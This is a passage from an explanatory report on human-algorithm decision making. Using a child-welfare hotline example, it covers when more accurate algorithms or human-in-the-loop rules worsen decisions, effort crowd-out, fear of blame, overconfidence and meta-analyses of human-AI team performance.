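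Xu states Proposition 10 for any caseworker whose cutoff differs from the agency's and whose impressions are never conclusive, but it can hold only if those impressions are also accurate enough. With cutoffs of 50% and 70%, they must be right more than about 60.4% of the time. If they were right only 60% of the time, no prediction would leave the caseworker's final belief below 50% after one impression and above 70% after another. The agency would then do at least as well by acting on every report itself, so Blackwell's theorem would apply to it and a more informative algorithm could not hurt. Under a human-in-the-loop rule, this condition is unnecessary because the agency has to rely on the caseworker, however little the caseworker knows.

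### How much to reveal

In the next example, an algorithm is useful, but not in its most informative form. Of 1,000 reports, 600 warrant investigation. The best available algorithm predicts a 90% chance that investigation is warranted for each of 500 reports and a 30% chance for each of the other 500.

The caseworker alone gets 800 reports right. The algorithm alone also gets 800 right, 450 by investigating the 500 reports at 90% and 350 by closing the 500 at 30%. A caseworker who sees the full predictions and has the final say gets only 750 right, fewer than either alone. At 90%, they close every report that reassures them and get 400 right. At 30%, they close everything and get 350 right. The result is worse because the caseworker is reluctant to investigate. A caseworker who shared the agency's cutoff would get 850 right by investigating every report at 90% and following their impressions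 at 30%.

When the prediction is 90%, the reluctant caseworker loses 50 correct decisions, which the agency can recover by acting on the prediction itself. When the prediction is 30%, this would not help, because the agency would close the reports just as the caseworker does. The agency needs the caseworker to act on worrying impressions, and the caseworker will do that only if the prediction is at least 36.8%.

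Proposition 8 gives the best way to arrange this, using a straight line between the agency's payoffs at the two most extreme predictions. Here those payoffs are 70% right at a prediction of 30% and 90% right at a prediction of 90%. At ρ, the line's height is 72.3%. The agency's payoff at ρ is 80%, so it does better to stop there than to use both extremes. If the payoff at ρ had been on or below the line, the most informative algorithm would have been best.

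The starting probability determines which prediction to soften. Here it is 60%, which is above ρ, so the agency keeps the high prediction and raises the low one to 36.8%. If only 35% of reports warranted investigation, the agency would keep the low prediction at 30% and cut the high one to 36.8%. With that algorithm, 77.3% of decisions would be right, compared with 71.7% with full predictions and 65% with none. If the starting probability were exactly ρ, the best algorithm would reveal nothing.

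To make the low prediction less extreme, the agency has the program move 64 of the 500 high-prediction reports, chosen at random, into the group of 500 low ones. Of the 564 reports now in that group, 208 (36.8%) warrant investigation, so the message the caseworker sees is true but less precise than it could be. The agency investigates the 436 reports still at 90% and gets 392 right. It delegates the other 564 to the caseworker, who gets 80% right, or about 451. Overall, 84.4% of the decisions are correct. Compared with disclosing everything and acting on it, the agency loses about 6 correct decisions on the 64 reports it moved and gains 50 on the 500 it had been closing.

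| Rules in force | What the algorithm predicts | Who decides | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop rule and accuracy mandate | 90% or 30% | The caseworker, always | 75% |
| Human-in-the-loop rule only | Nothing, or nothing low enough to deter the caseworker | The caseworker, always | 80% |
| Accuracy mandate only | 90% or 30% | The agency | 80% |
| Neither | 90% or 36.8% | The agency at 90%, the caseworker at 36.8% | 84.4% |

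Under the human-in-the-loop rule alone, the best possible version of the algorithm leads to 80% correct decisions, because the caseworker never gets more than 80% right at any prediction between 30% and 90%. In this example, dropping either rule raises accuracy by five percentage points, and dropping both raises it by more than nine.

A low message of exactly 36.8% leaves little room for error about the caseworker's cutoff. If the cutoff were really 71%, the caseworker would close all 564 reports and the share of correct decisions would fall to 74.9%, below what the full predictions would have achieved. Raising the low message to 40% adds a margin of safety and lowers the share only slightly, to 84.0%. The caseworker then follows their impressions as long as their cutoff is no higher than 72.7%.

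Variation among staff is also less of an obstacle than it might seem. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that private information smooths out the sender's payoff, and differences in cutoffs similarly break up the jump. If half the caseworkers had a cutoff of 65% and the other half 75%, the best low message would be 42.9%, and 83.6% of decisions would still be right. Those calculations rest on two large assumptions: that the agency knows the range of cutoffs and that caseworkers believe the message.

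### Why a minimum accuracy can bite

A law might set a minimum accuracy instead of demanding the greatest possible. Suppose it requires the algorithm to be right at least 75% of the time on its own, counting a prediction above 50% as a call to investigate and one below as a call to close. The full algorithm passes at 80%, but the softened one fails. It is right about 392 of the reports it marks as high and 356 of those it marks as low, which is 74.9%.

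No other algorithm with only two messages meets the minimum and works as well. Any version whose low message is 36.8% or higher is at most as informative as the softened one, so it is right at most 74.9% of the time and also misses the minimum. The low message must therefore be below 36.8%, where the caseworker closes everything. The agency then does best by using the full predictions, which gets 80% of decisions right. The minimum lowers the share of correct decisions by 4.4 percentage points, even though the softened algorithm misses it by less than a fifth of a point.

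Much of that loss depends on the restriction to two messages. With a third message, the agency could show the true prediction of 30% for about 14 of the 1,000 reports and either 36.8% or 90% for the rest. That algorithm is right 75% of the time on its own, which meets the minimum, and the agency and caseworker together are right 84.2% of the time. A higher minimum would make decisions worse, and a minimum of 80% would force the agency to show the true prediction for every report.

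A less accurate algorithm can also be more useful when its user makes mistakes. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, imagine a navigation app that shows a driver two of three possible routes. On her own, the driver chooses the best route 90% of the time and otherwise confuses it with the second-best. An app that ranked the routes exactly as she does would show her the best two, and she would keep making the same mistake. An app that wrongly ranked the worst route above the second-best would show her the best and the worst, and she would always choose correctly. The second app is more useful despite its less accurate ranking because it removes the route she confuses with the best one. In Xu's model, by contrast, the agency blurs a prediction that the caseworker would use correctly by their own standards.

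### Which kind of error to reduce

Unless the starting probability is exactly ρ, the best algorithm makes one of its two predictions as strong as it can. Xu calls this one-sided information, and in practice it can be described in terms of error rates. A false positive is a report that gets the high prediction but does not warrant investigation, and a false negative is one that gets the low prediction but does warrant it. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two possible states, these two kinds of error are enough to describe how sources of information compare.

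The full algorithm gives the high prediction to 50 of the 400 reports that do not warrant investigation (a false positive rate of 12.5%) and the low prediction to 150 of the 600 that do (a false negative rate of 25%). The softened version has a false positive rate of 10.9% and a false negative rate of 34.7%. It is less informative even though it has fewer false positives, because anyone with the full algorithm could produce it by garbling the full algorithm's predictions.

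An agency with money to improve its algorithm should therefore consider which error the money would reduce. Raising the high prediction from 90% to 95% would improve the best achievable result from 84.4% to 86.0%. Lowering the low prediction from 30% to 25% would gain nothing, because the agency would still choose to show 36.8%. If the caseworker instead investigated too readily, at a cutoff of 30%, the agency should spend the money on making low predictions more reliable. It might also have to hold the high predictions down to 63.2% so that a reassuring impression could still persuade the caseworker to close a report.

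The wording of an accuracy mandate matters for the same reason. In the main example, a rule limiting false positives to 12.5% would permit the softened algorithm, but a rule limiting false negatives to 25% would forbid it. In child welfare the second rule would probably be easier to defend in public, since a false negative may be a child in danger. But the full algorithm used alone leaves 150 such children without an investigation, while the softened algorithm used with the caseworker leaves about 42, because the caseworker catches four-fifths of the 208 that the algorithm wrongly marks as low.

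### When full accuracy is best after all

Very weak predictions do no harm. If the algorithm in the main example could only predict 50% or 70%, the caseworker would follow their own impressions after either prediction and get 80% right, the same as without the algorithm. The agency does best to disclose very strong predictions in full, because it agrees with the caseworker when the probability is close to 0% or 100% and has little need of the caseworker's impressions. The harm comes from predictions between these extremes. It appears in the main example when the low prediction moves closer to 0% while the high prediction stays at 90% and the starting probability stays at 60%.

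| Low prediction | Algorithm alone | Full predictions, best delegation | Best version, softened if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 72.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| 36% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 84.4% |
| 30% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

When the low prediction goes from 40% to 36%, the algorithm becomes 3.6 points more accurate, but the decisions become 8.4 points less accurate. The agency would soften any low prediction between about 22.7% and 36.8% and disclose everything outside that range. A mandate adopted for an algorithm in that range could become harmless as the technology improved, which is the opposite of what happened to the human-in-the-loop rule in the earlier comparison.

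Full disclosure is also best when the agency's and the caseworker's aims are close enough. With predictions of 90% and 30%, a caseworker with a cutoff of 63% would investigate after a worrying impression even when the prediction was 30%. The agency could then reveal every prediction, act on the high ones itself, leave the low ones to the caseworker and get 85% of cases right, slightly more than it gets by softening. So if the agency can lower the caseworker's cutoff by seven points to 63%, for instance by making investigations less burdensome, it has no reason to withhold anything.

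These rankings are based on the number of correct decisions, which is what the agency cares about. The caseworker also subtracts 0.4 for each investigation, which reverses the order of the four arrangements in the main example. For every 100 reports, the caseworker's score is 60.2 with both rules, 60.0 with only the accuracy mandate, 57.6 with only the human-in-the-loop rule, and 57.4 with neither. With both rules, the caseworker decides every case using the best information available, so by Blackwell's theorem no other arrangement in the table can give them a higher score. If the 0.4 reflects a real burden on families that the agency has overlooked, having both rules produces the best decisions of the four arrangements.

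## Can the same harm arise when both want the right answer?

In Xu's model, the caseworker does harm by closing reports that the agency would investigate on the same evidence. Even if the caseworker adopts the agency's 50% cutoff, removing that conflict, a prediction can still make decisions worse by changing how hard they look at a report, the personal consequences of a mistake, or how they weigh what they already know.

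### Why look at a report that the algorithm has already assessed?

Suppose half of all reports warrant investigation, and the caseworker's impressions are right 80% of the time, as before. The caseworker values a right decision at 1 and a wrong one at 0, but forming an impression now takes effort, which they count as a loss of 0.1. Without an algorithm, they would be right 50% of the time by guessing and 80% of the time by forming an impression. The improvement is worth 0.3 to them, more than the 0.1 they lose to effort, so they form an impression.

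An algorithm that predicts 32% for half of the reports and 68% for the rest is right 68% of the time on its own. Looking adds 12 points to that accuracy, so the caseworker keeps looking. If the predictions are 25% and 75%, looking adds only 5 points, so the caseworker stops looking and follows the prediction.

| Accuracy of the algorithm alone | Does the caseworker look? | Share right together |
|---|---|---|
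| No algorithm | Yes | 80% |
| 68% | Yes | 80% |
| 75% | No | 75% |
| 85% | No | 85% |

Any algorithm that is between 70% and 80% accurate leads to worse decisions than no algorithm, because the caseworker stops forming their own impression, an effect called effort crowd-out. Above 80%, that impression could no longer change the best decision, so decisions don't get worse when the caseworker stops forming one.

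The agency and the caseworker agree on the right decision for every report, but disagree about whether examining a report is worth the effort. For the caseworker, the 75% algorithm is an improvement, because they now score 0.75 instead of 0.70 (0.80 for accuracy minus 0.10 for effort). An agency that gave that effort the same weight would agree. It might have good reason to weigh effort this way if the time saved goes to reports that need it more.

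The damage is also more limited than in Xu's model. A caseworker who doesn't look into the case follows the prediction, so the pair never does worse than the algorithm alone. In that case, a human-in-the-loop rule means the caseworker signs off on the decision without adding any information to it.

### Is the most accurate algorithm the best teammate?

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, give the general rule for someone who can either accept a recommendation or solve the task themselves. Let a be their chance of being right if they solve it, λ the cost of solving it, and β the penalty for a wrong answer, with a right answer worth 1. They accept whenever the algorithm's confidence is at least

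a − λ/(1 + β).

For the caseworker above, the threshold is 0.8 − 0.1, or 70%. In Bansal and colleagues' main case, the person never makes a mistake, but solving a task subtracts 0.5 from the payoff and a wrong answer subtracts 1, so the threshold is 75%. At that threshold, someone who would certainly have been right knowingly accepts advice that has a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

So the algorithm's accuracy matters only on tasks where the person will accept its answer. A designer may do better with an algorithm that makes more mistakes overall but is confidently right about a group of cases the person would otherwise have to check. This argument involves no conflict of aims, since the team's score already deducts for the person's effort. It is also consistent with Blackwell's theorem, because neither algorithm has to be a garbled copy of the other.

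The evidence for it is thinner than the paper's title suggests. Bansal and colleagues compared models trained to maximize the team's expected score with models trained for accuracy, using simulated users who followed the rule above. On data constructed to illustrate the point, training a simple model for the team's score lowered its accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the expected score from 0.52 to more than 0.6. They also tested two kinds of model on four real datasets, two on credit, one on reoffending and one on hospital deaths. The expected score rose in six of the eight comparisons, but the score the team actually earned fell in all eight.

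In four of the eight, both scores ended at exactly 0.5, the score a perfect solver gets by doing every task alone. The new program's confidence had apparently become too low for anyone to rely on it. So the most accurate algorithm is not necessarily the best teammate, but these results give little reason to think the difference is often large.

### Does having the final say keep people working?

A person who expects an algorithm to overrule them has less reason to work. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this problem. An organization must choose among projects whose values are initially unknown. The AI discovers the values with probability E, without effort. A person discovers them with a probability equal to their effort. The person's favorite project is worth only a fraction α as much to the organization as the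 organization's own favorite. Whichever of the two has authority picks a project if it has learned the values, and otherwise accepts the other's suggestion.

If the AI holds authority, the person's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. With a simple cost of effort (half its square) and a success worth 1 to the person, they choose effort of exactly 1 − E. The organization's average payoff is then

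E + α(1 − E)².

When α is 0.8, the organization gets 0.80 with no AI. With an AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time, it gets 0.69, and it needs an AI that succeeds 75% of the time to get back to 0.80. If α is 1, so that both prefer the same project, every imperfect AI leaves the organization worse off than no AI would.

That last result comes from an extreme case, because with these costs a person working alone never fails, so the AI has nothing to improve. Athey and colleagues also prove that a better AI always helps if people's effort responds weakly enough to it, or if the person's aims are so far from the organization's that their effort is worth little.

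This model, unlike Xu's, includes an argument for human-in-the-loop rules: people work harder when they have the final say, because the AI's discoveries no longer make theirs redundant. Suppose E is 0.5 and each side values the other's favorite at 80% of its own. The person's effort is then 0.6 with authority and 0.5 without it. The organization still does slightly better by giving authority to the AI (0.70 against 0.68), because a person with the final say also gets their own favorite more often. If effort responded more strongly to incentives, giving the person authority could be better.

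Athey and colleagues describe cases where the organization should choose an unreliable AI, or an "antagonistic" one whose suggestions the person dislikes enough to work to avoid them.

### Recruiters who stopped reading

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from the early 2020s. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each decision had a right answer.

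He randomly assigned the recruiters to an algorithm that was right 100%, about 85%, or about 75% of the time, or to no algorithm, and told those with an algorithm how accurate it was. They practiced on 12 applications, with feedback after each, and then reviewed 32 without feedback. They earned their usual hourly rate and up to $20 more for accuracy. The website recorded how long they spent on each application and which parts of it they opened.

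Recruiters with the 75% algorithm judged applicants more accurately than those with the 85% algorithm. They spent longer on the applications and were less likely to accept the recommendation automatically. The difference came from the more experienced recruiters, as one would expect if they had the most to contribute by reading carefully.

The recruiters knew how good their algorithm was and had practiced with it, so a mistaken belief about its accuracy is an unlikely explanation. Some of the advantage of those with the weaker algorithm may have come from learning rather than effort, since they also got better at working with it over time. The bonus for accuracy evidently did not keep everyone reading.

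### Paying people to stay alert

A larger bonus would presumably have worked, but the bonus needed grows as the algorithm improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. AI tools tend to fail rarely and unpredictably, and keeping people watching for the failures costs an organization more as the tools become more reliable.

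The more accurate the algorithm, the larger the bonus needed to make a person check it. Suppose checking a case takes effort the person values at 50 cents and always catches a mistake, and the organization pays a bonus for each right outcome. Checking raises the chance of a right outcome only by the algorithm's error rate. If that rate is 10%, the bonus must be at least $5 a case to make checking worthwhile. If it is 1%, the bonus must be at least $50, and the organization pays it on nearly every case, including those where the person did nothing.

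Paying only for errors caught would be far cheaper. A $50 reward on one case in a hundred averages 50 cents a case, which just covers the cost of the attention. But someone would have to establish that the recommendation was wrong, and the scheme would need a penalty for false alarms.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested a bonus for thinking independently. They use the same choice between accepting and solving as Bansal and colleagues, and calculate that a bonus for each task the person solves correctly removes the distortion if it equals the cost of effort divided by the person's chance of being right. For the caseworker, the bonus would be 0.1/0.8, or 0.125.

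In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs with an algorithm's help. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves and the algorithm's confidence was low.

| Payment | Suggestions accepted without trying | Accuracy | Images completed |
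|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus where the algorithm was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonus on every image gave people a reason to cheat. Many chose to solve the image but then entered the algorithm's answer. The targeted bonus did better. It raised accuracy from 50% to 57% on images where people usually beat the algorithm.

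The fall in reliance is too large to be a fluke, but the evidence for a change in overall accuracy is weaker. Holstein and colleagues report that change as highly significant after weighting participants by the precision of their scores. But it is only 0.09 standard deviations, and with 60 people in each group, a difference that small would not normally stand out from chance. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by images completed suggests that they got about 15.4 images right in the time allowed, compared with 16.3 for the group with no bonus. Whether the bonus was an improvement overall depends, again, on how else the time could be used.

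### Blame for defying a recommendation

Now suppose looking takes no effort, but a mistake is worse for the caseworker if the algorithm had advised against it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models people in this position, such as a judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to jail them.

In the hotline office, let either kind of mistake cost 1, and let d be the extra personal cost of closing a report that the algorithm had flagged for investigation and that turns out to be serious. If p is the probability that the report is serious, closing it has an expected cost of p(1 + d), and investigating it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The caseworker closes the report only if

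p ≤ 1/(2 + d).

When the extra cost d is 0, the cutoff is 50%, the same as the agency's. When d is 1, the cutoff falls to 33% on flagged reports and stays at 50% on the rest. The recommendation therefore creates a disagreement interval from 33% to 50% on flagged reports.

Suppose the algorithm flags half of the reports, which it gives a 70% chance of being serious, and gives the rest a 30% chance. Working alone, the caseworker gets 80% right. On a flagged report, a reassuring impression lowers the probability to 37%. Without the flag, both would close the report, but with it the caseworker investigates to be safe. The caseworker therefore investigates every flagged report and gets 70% of those right, while still getting 80% right on the others. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every possible recommendation leads to worse decisions than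 no recommendation.

The example includes no penalty for a needless investigation, and McLaughlin and Spiess give reasons to expect such an imbalance. A judge who jails a harmless person may never learn of the mistake, because nobody sees what that person would have done if released. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have to justify it to an insurer but is rarely sued.

Fear of blame makes people follow recommendations too often, so it cannot make decisions worse than they would be if people always followed the recommendation. This caseworker overrules a flag only when the probability is below 33%, and the agency would want all of those reports closed. Making recommendations harder to overrule also doesn't always make people follow them. As described earlier, caseworkers in Allegheny County often closed reports flagged as mandatory, even though they needed a supervisor's approval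 to do so.

### Why the agency should flag fewer reports

McLaughlin and Spiess show that if caseworkers are more reluctant to defy one recommendation, such as a flag, than the other, the algorithm should generally give it less often. Each flag gives the caseworker information but also distorts their cutoff. On a borderline report, the information is almost no use because the algorithm could nearly as well have recommended the opposite, yet the distortion is as large as for any other flag. The algorithm should therefore not flag borderline reports.

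In their main example, the algorithm and the caseworker each see a different number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a report is serious if the two numbers add up to at least 1. Alone, the caseworker gets 75% of reports right. If the algorithm flags every report where its number is above 0.5, a caseworker who fears no blame gets 87.5% right.

A caseworker so afraid of blame that they never close a flagged report is right 81.3% of the time. If the algorithm flags only reports that score above 0.67, this rises to 83.3%, because the caseworker can use their own judgment on the reports it no longer flags.

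When the fear of blame is milder, the gain is almost zero. If the extra penalty for a blameworthy mistake is 1, the best threshold is about 0.53, and moving the threshold there from 0.5 improves accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. The general theorem holds only for small penalties and under some technical conditions, so it shows which way the threshold should move but doesn't guarantee a large benefit.

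A third message, "don't know", helps much more if people can act on it without fear of blame. With the best thresholds, the very fearful caseworker gets 90% right, close to the 91.7% a fearless one would get with the same three messages.

### Overconfidence and double-counting

A caseworker can share the agency's cutoff, look at every report and fear nobody, and still decide badly because they misjudge the evidence. Suppose their impressions are right 60% of the time, but they believe the figure is 80%. When the algorithm's prediction is 70%, a reassuring impression should lower their estimate only to 61%, which is still high enough to investigate. Instead, they lower it to 37% and close the report. Because they follow every impression, they decide correctly in 60% of cases, while the algorithm alone would be correct in 70%. People in the fact-checking experiment described earlier overrated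 their own information in much the same way.

Overconfidence makes the person with the final say worse than the algorithm because it leads them away from the prediction. The wish to save effort and the fear of blame could not do this, since both lead the person toward the prediction.

Another mistake is to count the same evidence twice, which economists call correlation neglect. Most of the earlier examples leave this out by assuming independent errors. Suppose half of all reports are serious, the family's file is right 80% of the time, the phone call is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. A caseworker who has both should follow the call when they conflict, which gives the right answer 90% of the time.

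The agency then introduces an algorithm that reads only the file, so it gives this caseworker no new information. A worrying file multiplies the odds by four. A caseworker who treats the algorithm's prediction as fresh evidence multiplies them by four again, to 16. A reassuring call divides the odds by nine, which should have been enough to decide against investigating. Instead, the odds are now 16/9, a probability of 64%, so the caseworker investigates. They now follow the file whenever it conflicts with the call, and the share of cases they get right falls from 90% to 80%.

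Double-counting can also waste useful evidence from the algorithm. Suppose the shared file is right 75% of the time, while the algorithm's further clue and the call are each right 70% of the time, all independently. Either party alone would follow the file and be right 75% of the time. Together they should choose the answer that at least two of the three sources support, which would be right 80.5% of the time. A caseworker who counts the file twice gives it more weight than the other two sources combined, so she always follows it and is still right only 75% of the time.

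### Believing the algorithm is better than it is

Mistaken beliefs about the algorithm affect effort too. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, consider a worker with limited time who sets up each project, lets an AI attempt it, and then reviews the result. More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. A more capable AI never reduces the number of successful projects if the worker knows how capable it is, but if the worker overrates it by enough, that number can fall, even below what the worker would achieve without the AI.

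In one case based on their formulas, the worker has 100 hours and each project takes an hour to set up. The chance that neither the AI nor the worker gets a project right is the AI's failure rate multiplied by e^(−t), where t is the hours spent on review.

| The AI's real success rate | What the worker believes | Projects attempted | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 47 | 31.8 |
| 20% | 35% | 68 | 34.0 |
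| 30% | 50% | 100 | 30.0 |
| 30% | 30% | 63 | 38.5 |

In the third row, the worker thinks the AI is good enough to skip review entirely. They attempt more than twice as many projects as they would alone but complete fewer. The AI is better than in the second row, but the same degree of overoptimism does more harm.

Qi and Wang prove a theorem about what can happen, but they do not measure how much workers actually overrate AI. Their model also includes a conflict of aims, because the firm pays for each use of the AI and the worker does not. As a result, even a well-informed worker attempts more projects, with less review, than the firm would like. A worker who underrates the AI reviews more carefully and may suit the firm better.

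Similarly, in Dell'Acqua's model, people who distrust an algorithm make better decisions because they keep looking. If the caseworker who stopped looking when the algorithm was 75% accurate had believed it was only 68% accurate, they would have formed their own impressions and got 80% right.

### Which remedy for which problem?

Wanting to avoid effort or blame is a form of preference misalignment. Someone who knows exactly how reliable the algorithm is may still decide that examining a case is not worth the trouble, or that overriding a flag is not worth the risk, when the agency would want them to do both. By contrast, someone who is overconfident or double-counts evidence is trying to do what the agency wants, and would change their decision if they understood the evidence.

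The four caseworkers above respond differently to the same two remedies. One is to teach them exactly how reliable each piece of evidence is and where the pieces overlap. The other is to triple what they gain from being right, leaving the burden of effort and the extra penalty for defiance unchanged.

| Caseworker | Share right now | With accurate beliefs | With triple the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
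| Finds looking too much trouble | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Fears blame for defying a flag | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Overrates their own impressions | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Counts the file twice | 80% | 90% | 80% |

Tripling the reward makes the extra five points from looking worth 0.15, which is more than the effort. The fearful caseworker's cutoff on flagged reports rises from 33% to 43%, so they close the flagged reports that leave a reassuring impression. The other two already believe they are making the best decision, so a larger reward gives them no reason to change it.

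Teaching can even backfire, since a caseworker who keeps looking only because they underrate the algorithm will stop once they learn how good it is. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that blame may come from the institution, through audits and lawsuits, or from the person's own tendency to feel a loss more keenly after going against advice. An agency could promise not to discipline anyone for overruling a flag, but that would do little about this tendency.

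An agency would first have to find out which problem it has. Records of what staff open and how long they spend, like those Dell'Acqua collected, could identify people who have stopped looking. How often staff overrule the algorithm is less informative. Overconfident caseworkers overrule it too often, but fearful caseworkers and those who count the file twice both overrule it too rarely, so their override rates would look much the same.

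## How often do a person and an algorithm together do worse than the better of the two alone?

People working with an algorithm did worse than the better of the two alone in 175 (56%) of 315 experimental results from decision tasks scored by accuracy. They did worse than the algorithm alone in 48%. Vaccaro and colleagues gathered these results in the review that supplied the earlier examples of hotel reviews and bird photographs. Some of the shortfalls may be due to chance, and one experiment can contribute several results, so the average size of the gap is more informative than the count.

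### The 2024 review

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report how well the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 results. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a human-in-the-loop rule requires.

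The experiments used different scales, so the review converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If participants' scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around their average, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Person and AI together, compared with | All 370 results | AI stronger alone (249) | Person stronger alone (121) |
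|---|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | +0.46 |
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| The AI alone | +0.30 | −0.53 | +2.20 |
| The worse of the two | +1.14 | +0.76 | +2.05 |

Each row comes from a separate statistical model, so figures that should be identical, such as the first two in the last column, differ slightly. On average, a person and an algorithm together do slightly worse than the better of the two alone, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

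The third row is the relevant one for a human-in-the-loop rule, because the rule prevents the AI from deciding alone. The average effect in that row is positive, though the interval just includes zero. It combines a medium-sized loss where the AI was stronger with a very large gain where the person was stronger. Similarly, in the worked examples from Xu's model, the same rule and caseworker improved on a weak algorithm's decisions but made a strong algorithm's decisions worse.

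The review provides less evidence about accuracy mandates, which require a more accurate algorithm in place of a less accurate one. Its experiments mostly compared having an algorithm with having none, and the second row of the table shows that people usually do better with one.

As the last row shows, the combination did far better on average than the worse of the two alone, whether the person or the AI was stronger. The combination can still do worse than both in individual experiments, but when it falls short of the better one, the person has typically improved with the AI's help and is still less accurate than the AI alone.

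### Who is stronger, and at what

A person who split the difference with the AI would always land between the two, so they could never beat both. People who were stronger than the AI did beat both on average when working with it, so they must have been choosing when to listen. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging which of the AI's answers to trust. This might explain why the two columns differ, but the review did not test it directly.

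The type of task mattered too. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination averaged −0.27 when people chose among options or gave a number, and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but only 34 results came from creative tasks, too few to establish that the gain is real. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference.

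Three experiments divided the work in advance instead of having the person and the AI each make a complete decision. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, a program learned to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify them. It kept the images it predicted it would classify better and passed the rest to the person. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the program alone. In another, physical therapists corrected the features that a program used to assess patients, and accuracy reached 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the program alone. In the third, people edited summaries written by an AI, and the edited summaries were slightly worse than the ones people wrote themselves. Three experiments are too few to show that dividing the work generally succeeds.

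The average gap between the combination and the better of the two alone shrank from −0.56 in 2020 to about zero in 2022 and 2023. Between 2020 and 2022, the combination's gain over the person alone barely changed, while its performance relative to the AI alone rose from −0.21 to +0.82. This suggests that the later experiments happened to use AI systems that were weaker relative to the participants, so better teamwork may not explain the smaller gap.

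Almost all the variation among the results comes from real differences between experiments, so the average poorly predicts the result in any particular office or hospital. The average also gives all errors equal weight. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping a person involved could be worthwhile, even if it lowers average accuracy, if the person prevents rare but disastrous mistakes.

### Experiments with generative AI

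Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, which writes text or produces images. They drew partly on earlier reviews in fields such as education, software engineering and clinical medicine. By late October 2026 they had found 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review.

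People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 on average, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This loss is larger than in the first review, but the intervals overlap and the experiments differ, so it is weak evidence that collaboration has deteriorated. Only 171 of the results, fewer than one in eleven, included a test of the AI alone, and researchers who run that test may choose different tasks from those who don't.

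Dividing the work was again associated with better results, and this time the association was statistically significant. Explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone, which the earlier review had not found. Both findings are exploratory, because experiments that divide the work or provide explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

AI agents carried out the new review, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each of three stages and had a second agent, built on a different family of models, check more. They caution that different models may make similar mistakes and that larger independent checks are needed.

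The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the systems it covers are probably older on average than those now in use. As AI improves, the combination could more often do worse than the better of the two alone, even as people make more accurate decisions with AI's help. In the bird experiment, people and the AI together were right 90% of the time, more often than either alone. If a newer AI were right 95% of the time and people using it were right 93% of the time, they would be more accurate than before, but the combination would count as a failure because the AI alone would do better.

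### Two accurate forecasters can still be a poor team

A person and a model can both be accurate and still do no better together than the better of the two does alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows mathematically that the gain from combining them also depends on whether they make the same errors.

Suppose an agency averages a person's forecast with an algorithm's, and neither tends to be too high or too low overall. The algorithm's typical error is 8 points and the person's is 10. The average beats the algorithm only if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.58, where 1 means they always err together and 0 means their errors are unrelated. If the person's typical error is 14 points, the correlation must be slightly below zero, so the person must tend slightly to err high when the algorithm errs low. Giving the better forecaster more weight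 would relax these conditions, but the agency would need to know how much weight to use.

On several real forecasting benchmarks, current models did not meet the conditions the paper derives. Prompts designed to make the models' errors offset people's errors had limited success. The paper suggests that developers may have to address the problem when they train the model.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

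When the task is to classify a photograph or spot a fake review, the person and the AI are given the same material, so the person has no extra information like the new allegation that the Colorado screening teams heard. This removes much of what the person could contribute and may make human involvement look worse than it would be in practice.

The same tasks seldom involve preference misalignment. A participant classifying birds, for example, has no reason to want a different answer from the one the experimenter wants. Poor results in such tasks therefore can't confirm Xu's explanation for why teams of people and machines perform badly. Teams often fall short even when everyone wants the right answer, and mistaken beliefs and lack of effort are more likely causes.

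### Radiologists with and without an algorithm

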